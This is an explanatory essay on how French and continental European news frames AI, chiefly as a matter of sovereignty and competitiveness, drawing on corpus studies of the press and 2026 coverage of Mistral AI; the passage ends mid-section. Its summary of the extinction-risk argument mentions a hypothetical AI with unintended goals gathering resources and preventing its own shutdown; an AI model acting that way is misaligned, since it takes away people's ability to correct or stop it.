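# Sovereignty and competitiveness in French and continental European news about AI

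## What a news frame is, and the European setting

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) in France, and in much of continental Europe, often presents the technology as a contest between the United States, China and Europe. In the usual version, Europe depends too much on American suppliers, European companies such as the Paris start-up Mistral AI need backing, and European law risks slowing them down. Researchers who study the press call a recurring way of presenting a subject a frame. The sovereignty frame presents AI as a question of who controls the technology and whether Europe depends on others for it. The competitiveness frame presents AI as an economic race in which the main danger is falling behind. The two often appear in the same article, but they can conflict. For example, a French bank that buys the best American model may become more competitive while increasing its dependence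 on a foreign supplier.

Journalists can also write about AI's present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and job loss, or about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Few articles have room for everything, so a newsroom's habits affect which dangers its readers hear about.

### The four functions of a frame

The standard definition comes from *Framing* (1993), by Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication. A writer frames an event by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, attributed it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors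 and presented American support for the other side as the solution. Many texts include only some of these four elements, and a single sentence can contain several.

Leaving information out of a text can matter as much as including it. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose A. The psychologists then described the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Now only 22% chose the certain option, although every option leaves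 200 survivors on average.

That is a strong effect, but the participants knew nothing about the disease beyond what was in the question. Newspaper readers already have their own views, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

Omission can also limit a debate. Entman writes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Politicians publicly debated those two, but hardly anyone prominent argued for negotiation, so reporters did not treat it as news. Debate about AI can be limited in the same way. A minister who wants subsidies for European companies and a founder who wants lighter rules disagree about the remedy, but both assume that the problem is Europe's lag.

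### Topic, tone and opinion

A frame differs from a topic, which is what an article is about. Immigration is a topic, and a journalist can frame it as a boost to the economy or as a drain on it (Das, Chandra and colleagues, 2024, *Media Framing through the Lens of Event-Centric Narratives*). Similarly, an article about the AI industry need not use the competitiveness frame.

Tone is harder to separate from framing, because loaded words often come with a frame. But *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) notes that emphasizing one aspect of an issue can distort it even when the language is unbiased. Entman similarly criticizes researchers who add up positive and negative remarks and treat the balance as the text's meaning.

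Reports on Mistral's fundraising of September 2026 show why the tally misleads. 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026) has a combative headline ("Facing the American giants, Mistral AI plays the European card"). La Clé Publique, a small independent outlet, is colder in the summary of *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), stressing that the supplier of the critical chips is still American. The tone differs, but both outlets use the sovereignty frame, judging Mistral by how far it frees Europe from American companies.

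A frame is also different from an opinion. A columnist could call European independence in AI hopeless and still use the sovereignty frame, while a reporter with no declared view can use it without noticing. Reuters published the Mistral story in English and French under sober headlines. The English version, Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, refers to "the three-year-old AI company" in its opening sentence. *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds* (2026), the French version, has "le champion français" at the same point. Neither article reads as an opinion piece, but only the French opening presents Mistral as a national contender.

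### Wording and choice of story

An outlet can frame an issue through the words it uses or through the stories it chooses to run. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, measured the two separately in 902,111 headlines that 25 French outlets published between 2022 and 2025. To measure wording, Sobhy used software to detect loaded vocabulary, blame, threat and headlines phrased as questions. For example, "Les migrants envahissent" (migrants are invading) presents a threat that "Des migrants arrivent" (migrants are arriving) does not. To measure selection, Sobhy sorted the headlines into ten kinds of story, such as policy, crime and conflict, and compared each outlet's mix with the average.

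Outlets with unusual wording also tended to have an unusual mix of stories. The correlation was 0.736, so one accounts for about 54% of the variation in the other. With only 25 outlets the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.94), but individual cases support the distinction between wording and story choice. TF1 Info, the news brand of a large private broadcaster, chose roughly the same kinds of story as everyone else but worded them distinctively. The Sunday paper *Le Journal du dimanche* had an unusual mix of stories but used wording similar to that of other outlets.

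The headlines came from politics, economy and society pages in general, so these figures don't measure AI coverage in particular, but the same distinction applies to it. An editor who covers every European funding round and ignores every failed safety test frames AI as a race, even if the prose is neutral. Sobhy's method would only partly detect this, because it examines published headlines and cannot show which events outlets left out, such as a warning about extinction that no newspaper reported.

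### One headline under three frames

On the morning of 8 September 2026, after Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion, the technology site Numerama published Baba Aissa's *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (2026). The full headline translates as "Mistral raises 3 billion euros to establish sovereign AI as the 'new technological frontier'", though the French verb *imposer* is a little more forceful than "establish".

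Entman's functions fit it unevenly. The adjective "sovereign" implies the *problem*, since sovereign AI is only worth announcing if somebody else controls the AI that people use now. The *cause* is missing, so readers have to supply the American companies that 24matins named in its headline. The *moral judgement* is favourable, since sovereignty and new frontiers are both things to admire. The *remedy*, money for Mistral, is the clearest part. The word *pour* ("to") presents a private financing as a means to a larger end, whereas the Reuters headlines give the valuation and no purpose.

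Most of this language came from the company and clearly resembles its English press release, which StorageNewsletter reprinted as *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). (Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model.) Numerama put quotation marks around "new technological frontier", which attributes the phrase to someone else, but not around "sovereign". Entman calls the frame in a news text an imprint of power because it shows whose version of events prevailed. Mistral's version prevailed here, at least in the headline, although reporting how a company plans to spend its money is also ordinary journalism.

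Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, makes the longer argument behind the adjective "souveraine" in a statement on the company's European policy site. He describes a growing technological gap that leaves Europeans reliant on foreign powers, warns of economic decline and eroded democratic freedoms, and offers European talent and industry as the solution. The statement performs all four functions of a frame. Readers who already know the argument can recall it from the word "souveraine" alone.

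The same event could have produced other headlines. Here are two invented ones:

- **Extinction risk:** "Mistral raises €3 billion to train more powerful AI that nobody knows how to control"
- **Present harms:** "Mistral raises €3 billion to sell AI to big employers, and staff fear for their jobs"

Both headlines start from facts in the press release, where Mistral says it will buy more computing power to train its models and has more than 125 large companies as customers. A reporter would still need a researcher to support the end of one headline and a trade union to support the end of the other.

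| | Numerama's headline | Extinction-risk headline | Present-harms headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Others control the AI that Europe uses (implied) | Humans may lose control of AI | People lose their work |
| Cause | Not stated | Companies train stronger models without knowing how to control them | Employers buy AI that can replace staff |
| Moral judgement | Independence is admirable | The project is reckless | Workers pay for other people's gains |
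| Remedy | Fund Mistral | Not stated; perhaps a halt | Not stated; perhaps protection for workers |
| What a reader does not learn | What the AI does, to whom, and whether it is safe | Who owns the AI, and whom it affects today | Whether Europe depends on foreign suppliers, and what later systems might do |

Numerama's headline presents the €3 billion as a remedy, while the invented headlines present it as part of the problem. Someone worried about sovereignty cares about the story because Mistral is French. To someone worried about extinction, a French laboratory is as dangerous as a Californian one with equally capable models, and another competitor may increase the danger.

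Another coder might fill in the table differently. When two outsiders independently labelled 499 of Sobhy's headlines, their agreement was 0.61 for threatening language and 0.54 for loaded vocabulary, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Souveraine" is the kind of word that coders label differently. It can be patriotic praise or a product description, as in the press release, where sovereign AI means that a customer keeps control of its own data, models, computing and working systems.

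### The French press

Seven national dailies and one news agency supply much of the French coverage of AI. The visit figures below are monthly averages for websites and apps in 2025, from the *Bilan numérique 2025* by ACPM, which certifies French circulation figures.

| Title | Character | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| *Le Figaro* | Conservative | 212 million |
| *Le Monde* | Centre-left, the usual paper of record | 188 million |
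| *Libération* | Left | 34 million |
| *Les Échos* | Business, favourable to markets | 27 million |
| *L'Humanité* | Left, historically communist | 5.5 million |
| *La Croix* | Catholic | 5.4 million |
| *La Tribune* | Business | 4.3 million |

The ranking of the top newspapers depends on whether one counts visits or readers. *Le Monde* had 10.2 million readers over 30 days and *Le Figaro* had 8.4 million, according to ACPM's *OneNext S2 2025*, which counts print and digital readers. *Le Monde* also has more digital subscriptions, with over 600,000 to *Le Figaro*'s 315,000, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

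These titles account for less of what French people read than their prestige suggests. National dailies make up 19% of the copies in ACPM's *Déclaration sur l'honneur OJD 2025* (2026), and regional dailies 37%. The country's best-selling daily, *Ouest-France*, is regional. A study that samples only the Paris papers is therefore a better guide to what politicians and executives read than to what most people read.

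Agence France-Presse (AFP), the Paris news agency, sells its reports to other newsrooms, so a phrase from one AFP journalist can appear in dozens of outlets within the hour. AFP and *Le Monde* both have agreements with AI companies. *Le Monde* signed one with OpenAI in 2024, and AFP agreed in January 2025 to supply its articles to Mistral's chatbot. Industrial groups own several dailies: the Dassault group, which makes fighter aircraft, owns *Le Figaro*; the luxury group LVMH owns *Les Échos*; and the shipping company CMA CGM owns *La Tribune*. CMPF's *France 2026* (2026), from a media-pluralism centre at the European University Institute, describes the concentration of French media as very high. These ties are a reason to check whether owners or partners influence what reporters write about AI, but they do not prove such influence.

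### The AI Act, extinction risk and French independence

The AI Act is a European Union law of 2024 that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess credit count as high-risk, and their providers must manage the risks, check the data, keep records and allow human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Open-weight models below that level are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Fines for banned practices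 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the law deals with present harms, though the systemic-risk rules come closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI. Whether the Act holds European companies back is disputed.

Extinction risk often appears in the news as "existential risk", a broader term that also covers a permanent loss of human control. The argument for it begins with the fact that developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and have no reliable way to check what goals the training has produced. A system that surpassed humans at planning and research, and had goals its makers never intended, would have reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger with pandemics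 and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, the French researcher who shared the award with them, rejects the argument.

French governments argued for technological independence long before the current debate about AI. In the 1960s, President Charles de Gaulle built a national nuclear deterrent and took France out of NATO's integrated military command. During the same decade, Washington blocked the sale of an American supercomputer intended for the French nuclear programme, and General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. De Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a French computer industry. Its main company lasted about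 ten years before merging with an American-linked rival. Airbus and the Ariane rocket, European projects with strong French backing, fared far better, so journalists writing about Mistral can cite the Plan Calcul as a warning or these projects as successes.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 extended the argument to data, and President Emmanuel Macron's national strategy of 2018 extended it to AI. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic. In their report on Mistral's fundraising, Landauro and Howcroft cited that decision as a sign of how urgent technological independence had become for Europe.

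## What studies of the French press have measured

Researchers have counted French articles about AI several times and consistently found that governments and technology companies get most of the attention and that articles promoting AI outnumber critical ones. None of these studies counted how often articles used the sovereignty frame, though, and the French corpora (collections of texts) devoted to AI all end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

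Tsimpoukis (2025) is the most detailed study of the national papers. It covers 13,795 articles published in nine national titles between January 2012 and June 2022. Tsimpoukis searched a press database for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning", but left out the abbreviation "IA" because it would have returned too many irrelevant texts. Sobhy cites the corpus as an example of French framing research on a single topic.

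### How word counts become frames

Nobody could hand-code that many articles at reasonable cost, so Tsimpoukis used a method that the French researcher Max Reinert developed for finding themes in large bodies of text. The software receives no list of frames to look for. It works roughly like this:

1. It cuts every article into passages of a few dozen words and reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "investit" and "investissent" count as the same verb.
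2. It builds a table with a row for each passage and a column for each word, and marks which words each passage contains.
3. It splits the passages into two groups whose vocabularies differ as much as possible. Then it splits the largest remaining group in the same way, and repeats this until it has a set of "lexical classes".
4. For each class, it lists the words that turn up there more often than chance would predict.
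5. The researcher reads those words and some typical passages, and gives the class a name.

An invented example shows how the fourth step works. Suppose 200 of 1,000 passages belong to one class, and 100 of the 1,000 contain the word "start-up". If the word were unrelated to the class, about 20 of those 100 passages would belong to it. Suppose 60 do. The usual test sorts the passages into four groups, by whether they contain the word and whether they belong to the class. For each group, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the four results. The total here is 111, and chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so "start-up" goes on the list for that class. Tsimpoukis dates the arrival of new frames by using the same test to check whether a class is unusually common in a particular year.

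Tsimpoukis treats each class as a frame, but a class is a group of passages with similar vocabulary, and people who disagree often use the same words. "Europe must fund AI start-ups to escape dependence on Google" and "Public money for AI start-ups is a gift to Google's future suppliers" would probably fall in the same class, although they make opposite judgements. In Entman's terms, the method is good at finding what a passage is about but poor at finding its moral judgement or remedy.

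### Governments and companies at the centre

The number of articles per year ranged from 82 to 2,925. The risks of AI were among the first topics to stand out, becoming unusually common in 2015 after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, not extinction. French newspapers were therefore reporting warnings from famous scientists three years before France had a national AI strategy.

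Coverage changed in 2018, when President Macron announced the strategy and the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on AI for the government. The number of articles jumped, and new classes appeared about national politics, geopolitics, regulation and Europe's stance towards American and Chinese technology companies. For 2016 to 2019, Tsimpoukis gives two shares:

- **22.55%** of the corpus concerned government announcements, AI conferences and financial support for French start-ups.
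- **18%** concerned the international economy and the activities of the American and Chinese technology giants.

Together they make up about two-fifths of the text. This figure measures how much space the subject matter of the sovereignty and competitiveness frames took up, not how much of the coverage used those frames. A report on a conference in Lyon or on Amazon's investments would count towards it even if the report never mentioned Europe's dependence or France's place in a race. Tsimpoukis writes that several of the classes carry the government's vision of France as a "start-up nation" and its emphasis on digital sovereignty, but doesn't give a figure for how often. It is unknown how much of the two-fifths argued for European independence.

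Tsimpoukis also used software that recognises names, and mapped the people and organisations that appeared together more than 30 times in the articles of 2016 to 2019. Four groups dominated:

- technology companies and their bosses, including Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg
- French and European politics, including Macron, Villani, the finance minister Bruno Le Maire and the European Commission
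- carmakers such as Toyota, Ford and Volkswagen
- defence, aerospace and security firms such as Airbus, Thales and Dassault

The only exception was a small group made up of *L'Humanité*, the Communist Party, the CGT trade union and the national ethics committee. Tsimpoukis concludes that industry and government monopolised the discussion. The map shows less than that, because a name counts whether the journalist is quoting Google, praising it or accusing it of something. The threshold of 30 also removes anyone who appeared only occasionally, which is the normal situation of a campaigner or an academic critic. (Dassault owns *Le Figaro*, but the map doesn't show which papers mentioned the group.)

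Still, the missing topics fit the same pattern as the names. Tsimpoukis found no class about AI's environmental impact or about the low-paid workers who label its data. Both were real issues by 2019, but no minister or large company was making announcements about them.

Talk of catastrophe was easier to find on social media. When Tsimpoukis applied the same method to 63,213 French-language Facebook posts, a class about the apocalypse made up 5.23% of the corpus from 2016 onwards. Groups devoted to mysticism and literature were over-represented among those posting it. One post listed AI taking control alongside nuclear war, zombies, mutants and extraterrestrials. Some leading AI researchers would later ask newspapers to take the idea of AI taking control seriously.

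### Half the corpus comes from two business papers

Two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, supplied half of the newspaper articles.

| Title | Articles | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| *Les Échos* | 4,078 | 30% |
| *La Tribune* | 2,827 | 20% |
| *Le Figaro* | 2,405 | 17% |
| *Le Monde* | 2,113 | 15% |
| *Libération* | 647 | 5% |
| *La Croix* | 535 | 4% |
| *La Correspondance économique* | 495 | 4% |
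| *Aujourd'hui en France* | 417 | 3% |
| *L'Humanité* | 268 | 2% |

(The individual counts add up to ten fewer than the stated total.)

Business papers probably raise both of the shares above, because they write about funding, markets and industrial policy whatever the technology is. If government announcements and start-up support made up 30% of the text in the two business dailies and 15% elsewhere, the average would be about 22.5%, close to the published figure, but a reader of *Le Monde* or *Libération* would have seen half as much of this coverage as a reader of *Les Échos*. Tsimpoukis doesn't give the shares by newspaper, so we can't check this.

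An article count also doesn't measure what people read. *Les Échos* contributed almost twice as many articles as *Le Monde*, but *Le Monde* had about seven times as many visits in 2025.

Tsimpoukis compared the newspapers' vocabularies using a measure that runs from 0, when two bodies of text use the same words equally often, to 1, when they share no words. From 2020 to 2022, the papers formed two groups. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* used similar language and wrote a lot about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation. *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about the economy, innovation and national policy.

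Events help explain why the left-leaning papers became more critical. Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019, governments deployed biometric surveillance during the pandemic, and in 2021 the French parliament voted to let the police film from drones, a provision the Constitutional Council then struck down. Reporters could investigate these specific uses of the technology and interview their opponents.

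Tsimpoukis describes the split as one between left and right. That may be correct, but two of the three papers on the right are business dailies, which would write about the economy whatever their politics. Only *Le Figaro* is a general newspaper with a conservative line, so its position among the business papers is the best evidence for a political split, though it is only one case.

### Promise and criticism in 45,608 articles

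A larger French corpus comes from Shaping AI, a project that compared debates about AI in France, Germany, Britain and Canada. The project began in December 2020 and looked at the media, policy and research, according to *Shaping 21st Century AI*, a summary on the website of the French national research agency (ANR). The médialab, a research laboratory at Sciences Po in Paris, coordinated it.

Crépel's slides, *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (2023), describe the French press corpus, which contains 45,608 articles from 281 sources, published between January 2011 and January 2021. The sources include local and specialist titles as well as the Paris dailies, so the corpus doesn't depend on two business papers as Tsimpoukis's does. It also covers a wider subject, because the search terms included "algorithme". An article qualified only if one of the terms appeared in its headline or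 opening paragraph.

Four people independently labelled 2,000 articles as neutral, critical or promising, based on the headline and opening. The team used these labels to train a program that sorted the whole corpus. It classed 32,447 articles (71%) as neutral, 8,900 (20%) as promising and 4,261 (9%) as critical. There were 2.1 promising articles for each critical one.

How far can one trust that ratio? The team checked the program by hand on 200 articles, and the slides give the results as percentages for three classes numbered 0, 1 and 2. The order on the slide suggests neutral, criticism and promise, and the arithmetic confirms it. The percentages imply that the program put 140 articles in class 0, 19 in class 1 and 41 in class 2, which is close to the 71%, 9% and 20% of the full corpus. If classes 1 and 2 were the other way round, the program would have found twice as much criticism as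 promise, the opposite of its result for the full corpus. Working back from the percentages gives these counts:

| | Human label | Program's label | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 136 | 140 | 118 |
| Criticism | 16 | 19 | 9 |
| Promise | 48 | 41 | 31 |

The program classified 158 of the 200 articles (79%) correctly, mostly because neutral articles are common and easy to classify. It did much worse on critical articles. People agreed with only 9 of its 19 "critical" labels, and it missed 7 of the 16 articles that people had labeled critical.

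The program's errors also mean that the published figures probably understate how positive French coverage was. People labeled 48 articles promising and 16 critical, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the program's labels for the same articles give 2.2 to 1. Applying the same correction to the full corpus changes the counts from 8,900 promising and 4,261 critical articles to roughly 10,400 and 3,600, or 2.9 to 1.

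They may not, however, because the correction depends on only 16 critical articles. With so few, the 95% range for the hand-coded ratio runs from about 1.7:1 to about 5:1, which includes the program's 2.1:1. Promise still clearly outnumbered criticism, but the exact margin is uncertain.

The program's many errors would also hide much of any change over time. In *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024) found that the ratio of promise to criticism in the same corpus stayed stable over the decade. They point out that this contradicts earlier research on fewer, mainstream outlets, in which coverage grew more critical. But if the program's error rates stayed the same and the true share of critical articles doubled from 8% to 16%, the share it detected would rise only from 9.5% to about 13.6%. A real but moderate increase in criticism could therefore easily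 look like stability.

That is compatible with Tsimpoukis's finding that newspapers on the left became more critical around 2020. The two results also cover different outlets and years, and the médialab's corpus stops at the beginning of 2021, when the change Tsimpoukis describes had barely begun.

The neutral articles, the largest category at 71%, may matter most for the sovereignty and competitiveness frames. A coder could reasonably mark a headline such as "France invests €1.5 billion in AI" as neutral, because it contains no promise or criticism. Counting articles by tone doesn't show that such a headline still presents AI as something a country invests in and leaves out whether the systems are safe.

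### Prophecy, criticism and French examples

Critical articles about AI include both warnings about human extinction and complaints about a biased exam algorithm. In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) proposed a way to separate these two kinds of criticism. Their data are British and American, so their figures don't measure French coverage, but the distinction is useful and the médialab adopted it in its French work.

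They collected 29,342 articles from 47 general newspapers and news outlets, published from 2015 to 2019, and found 2,091 that criticised AI, or 7.1%. When they mapped the vocabulary of these articles, two regions appeared at opposite ends:

- **Algorithms.** These articles deal with systems already in use, such as Facebook's news feed, search engines and facial recognition. The complaints are about bias, censorship and surveillance, and the victims are identifiable people, such as black defendants or Facebook users. The events take place now, or in the recent past or near future.
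- **Robots.** These articles deal with autonomous machines that might replace, dominate or destroy people. The victims are "workers" or "humankind", and the dates are distant or vague.

Crépel and Cardon call the first kind of writing criticism and the second prophecy. Articles they labelled "Future of AI" made up 18% of the critical ones, or about 1.3% of the whole corpus. This group includes a 2016 *Express* headline in which an expert warned that AI could destroy humanity "within decades", but also predictions that AI will create a "useless class" of people, so the share about extinction was smaller. Neither the médialab's French work nor Tsimpoukis treats extinction risk as a separate category, so there is no comparable French figure.

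"Prophecy" is a loaded word because it suggests that warnings about autonomous machines come from myth and science fiction. Crépel and Cardon do trace much of the appeal of such warnings to films and novels, but the distinction depends on when the harm would happen and how independent the machine is, not on how good the evidence is. A geologist's earthquake forecast also concerns a distant date and unnamed victims. A newsroom that adopted this distinction could treat a technical argument about loss of control as folklore because of its timescale.

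The categories also rest on the assumption that machines acting on their own belong to the future. That was mostly true when Crépel and Cardon wrote, before ChatGPT, and they found that criticism of algorithms was much closer to what machine learning could do.

Gourlet and colleagues extended the idea to positive and negative articles in the French corpus. They divided the coverage into four genres, according to whether an article is for or against AI and whether it is about AI in general or a particular use.

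| | Critical | Promising |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Fears for "humanity", "civilisation" or democracy, with world figures and institutions such as UNESCO | Laboratory feats such as the Go program AlphaGo, mostly by large American companies |
| A particular use | Disputes over French systems, with named opponents, lawsuits and protests | Products on the market, often from French start-ups, with hospitals or businesses vouching for them |

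Most writing about extinction would belong in the top left. According to Gourlet and colleagues, that genre has few French actors and little connection to French politics, and it often treats technology itself as the main actor. The bottom left, by contrast, contains disputes such as the one over Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates university places. Students and teachers had experienced the platform, and groups formed to challenge it. Some of these disputes changed how a system worked.

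Nationality appears in the four genres, although none of them is defined by who owns the technology. The spectacular demonstrations came mostly from American companies, and French firms appeared mainly as suppliers of useful applications, for example in health. These articles presented this as good news, whereas the sovereignty frame describes roughly the same situation as a problem.

The genres also affect what people think can be done about AI. Gourlet and colleagues argue that French coverage offered two main ways of dealing with it, testing or regulation, and that this reduced the debate to innovation versus regulation. They held workshops with 25 French practitioners to look for other possibilities. One journalist they quote recalled a 2017 article about AlphaGo and its maker's plans to cure diseases and save energy. The journalist noticed that later coverage turned to bias and job losses,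 but thought the underlying story was still about a powerful technology that the public could do little about.

### The race in 82 headlines

The best source on how French headlines present AI as a contest is a small study, since large corpora reveal little about this. In *La lexie intelligence artificielle dans les titres de presse français*, Bertin (2023) read 82 headlines and standfirsts (the summary lines under a headline) that mentioned AI in six national dailies between January 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 38 came from *Le Figaro*, 24 from *Le Monde*, 10 from *La Croix*, 4 from *Libération*, and 3 each from *L'Humanité* and *Aujourd'hui en France*.

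Of the 38 articles in *Le Figaro*, 17 were about business and 5 about ethics. In *Le Monde*, business and ethics each accounted for about a quarter of the articles. Bertin concludes that enthusiasm for the technology and its economic prospects was much stronger than concern about it.

In headlines that present AI as a marvel, AI is the subject of the verb, as in *Libération*'s "L'intelligence artificielle fait chanter les morts" (AI makes the dead sing). In business headlines, the subject is a company and AI is an industry it enters or invests in, as when *Le Figaro* reported that the chip maker STMicroelectronics was strengthening its position "in" artificial intelligence. When AI is described as an industry, it makes sense to ask which country is ahead.

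In March 2021, *Le Figaro* quoted the claim that "in AI, the French are ultra-high-performing". In May, it ran the headline "Intelligence artificielle : la France en retard" (France is behind). Both claims use the competitiveness frame, measuring France against other countries, and both came from companies with something to gain. The first appeared in an article about the head of BCG Gamma, a consultancy's AI division, which was recruiting in France. The second came from a study by IBM, which sells AI to businesses and had found French firms slow to adopt it.

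A paper can also write about the race in order to criticise it. In April 2021, *L'Humanité* published a column headlined "L'intelligence artificielle, la course à la puissance" (the race for power), in which the politician Francis Wurtz discussed a book on the geopolitics of AI. Wurtz stressed the social, democratic and ethical problems. A program that counts words such as "race" and "power" might group this column with articles from *Le Figaro*'s business pages.

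Bertin's examples also include the first reactions to the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. *Le Figaro* put it on the front page under a headline about Europe wanting to protect its citizens, and explained that the law would encourage AI as well as ban some uses. In June, *Le Monde* ran an opinion article by a judge and a computer scientist who complained that the proposal neglected citizens and left private companies free to do as they liked. In November, it ran another by a lawyer who welcomed the proposal. None of the headlines Bertin quotes makes the overregulation claim, but Bertin quotes only some of the 82.

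Bertin interpreted a small sample alone, with no second coder to check the results. The risk of misreading is clearest with *Libération*, which Bertin describes as carefree about AI because its four headlines were about depression treatment, music and theatre. Tsimpoukis used the full text of many more articles from overlapping years and placed *Libération* among the papers most concerned with facial recognition and civil liberties. Tsimpoukis is more likely to be right about the newspaper, since four headlines are far too few to establish its attitude.

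People sometimes cite an even smaller study as evidence that Europeans cover AI more cautiously than Americans. In *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Duberry and Hamidi (2021) analysed 35 articles from a 30-day period that mentioned both AI and Covid-19. They found more optimism than pessimism in the American coverage and a more even balance in the European articles. They suggest that the difference followed the course of the pandemic, which had already peaked in Europe but had not yet hit the United States hard. The only American newspaper in the sample was the *New York Times* and the only French one was *Le Monde*, and with an average of seven articles from each of the five outlets, the study is too small to support any conclusion about France.

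### The years since ChatGPT

There appears to be no published count of how the French press framed AI between 2023 and 2026. The French corpora on AI end before Mistral was founded in 2023, so they contain no articles about the company, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the final negotiations over the AI Act or the Paris summit of 2025.

Sobhy's headlines run to the end of 2025, but they don't fill the gap, because Sobhy did not count those about AI separately and left out the technology and science sections. Someone could make a first estimate of how common each frame is on the pages Sobhy covered by searching the headlines for "IA" and counting how often "souveraineté", "retard" or "extinction" appears nearby.

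The older results are weak evidence of what such a count would find. Before 2022, most French readers knew AI through other people's announcements, and France had no well-known developer of large language models for reporters to follow. Both changed within a year. Reporters may well still cover AI through ministers and companies, and Mistral gave them a French company to cover, but this is a guess because nobody has counted the articles.

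## Strategic autonomy and what "sovereign AI" means in the news

To count how often AI coverage uses the sovereignty frame, a researcher would first have to define "sovereign". The word can refer to the law that governs a service, where the service stores data, the nationality of the company that owns it, or control over the chips and models. Writers also switch between sovereignty and competitiveness, sometimes within one sentence.

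### Autonomy, sovereignty, competitiveness and protectionism

- **Strategic autonomy** is the ability of the European Union or a state to act in essential fields without needing another power's consent.
- **Digital sovereignty** is strategic autonomy applied to data, computing, software and AI models.
- **Competitiveness** is the ability of a country's companies to hold their own against foreign ones on price and quality.
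- **Protectionism** is shielding those companies from foreign rivals, for example with tariffs or by reserving public contracts for them.

A policy can serve one of these aims and harm another. A rule that forced French hospitals to use European AI would be protectionist, and it might increase autonomy while making the hospitals less efficient.

News texts often treat sovereignty and competitiveness as one aim. In June 2026 the French news and opinion site Atlantico ran the headline *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) ("Can Mistral save Europe from its lag in AI?"). The headline is about competitiveness, but the summary beneath it describes Mistral as embodying the hopes and limits of a European "souveraineté numérique" (digital sovereignty) still to be built. But Europe could catch up while still running everything on American chips, or become more independent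 while remaining behind.

Sovereignty and competitiveness came into conflict in October, when the German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral for Chinese models. According to the summary of Atlantico's *Mistral, Ecosia et la souveraineté numérique européenne, une fracture franco-allemande exposée* (2026), Ecosia chose "la performance au détriment du local" (performance at the expense of local suppliers). This wording reduces sovereignty to buying local, which is closer to protectionism.

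Politicians and officials also mix sovereignty with competitiveness. *Wake-up call* (Rennolds, 2026), a Euronews round-up, quotes the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who wrote that in the AI "race" a nation that depends on others can be "unplugged overnight". But a country can fall behind in AI without losing access to it. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, presents European models as a matter of "emancipation, data sovereignty, talent attraction, and ultimately, economic competitiveness".

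France and Germany initiated a summit on European digital sovereignty, held in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Yet *France doesn't want to be a digital colony*, in the German magazine Kulturaustausch, reports a demand from the summit for Europe to take a leading role in AI, which is a competitive aim. It also mentions a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply the public sector. Whether that counts as autonomy or protectionism depends partly on whether the two companies would have won an open tender. By the time EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, an American export order had become the best example in support of the sovereignty argument.

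### Four things "sovereign" can refer to

When Mistral signed an agreement with Samsung in September 2026, an Atlantico headline called the result "sovereign AI, on rental". According to the summary of the article, *L'IA souveraine en location* (2026), the capital, processors and distribution behind European AI remain largely foreign. Mistral is still a French company, so the headline is ironic only if "sovereign" also means having control over those resources.

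The *law* that applies to a supplier determines which governments can give it orders. An American company has to obey American orders even when its customers and servers are in France. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, allows American authorities to demand data that such a company holds abroad.

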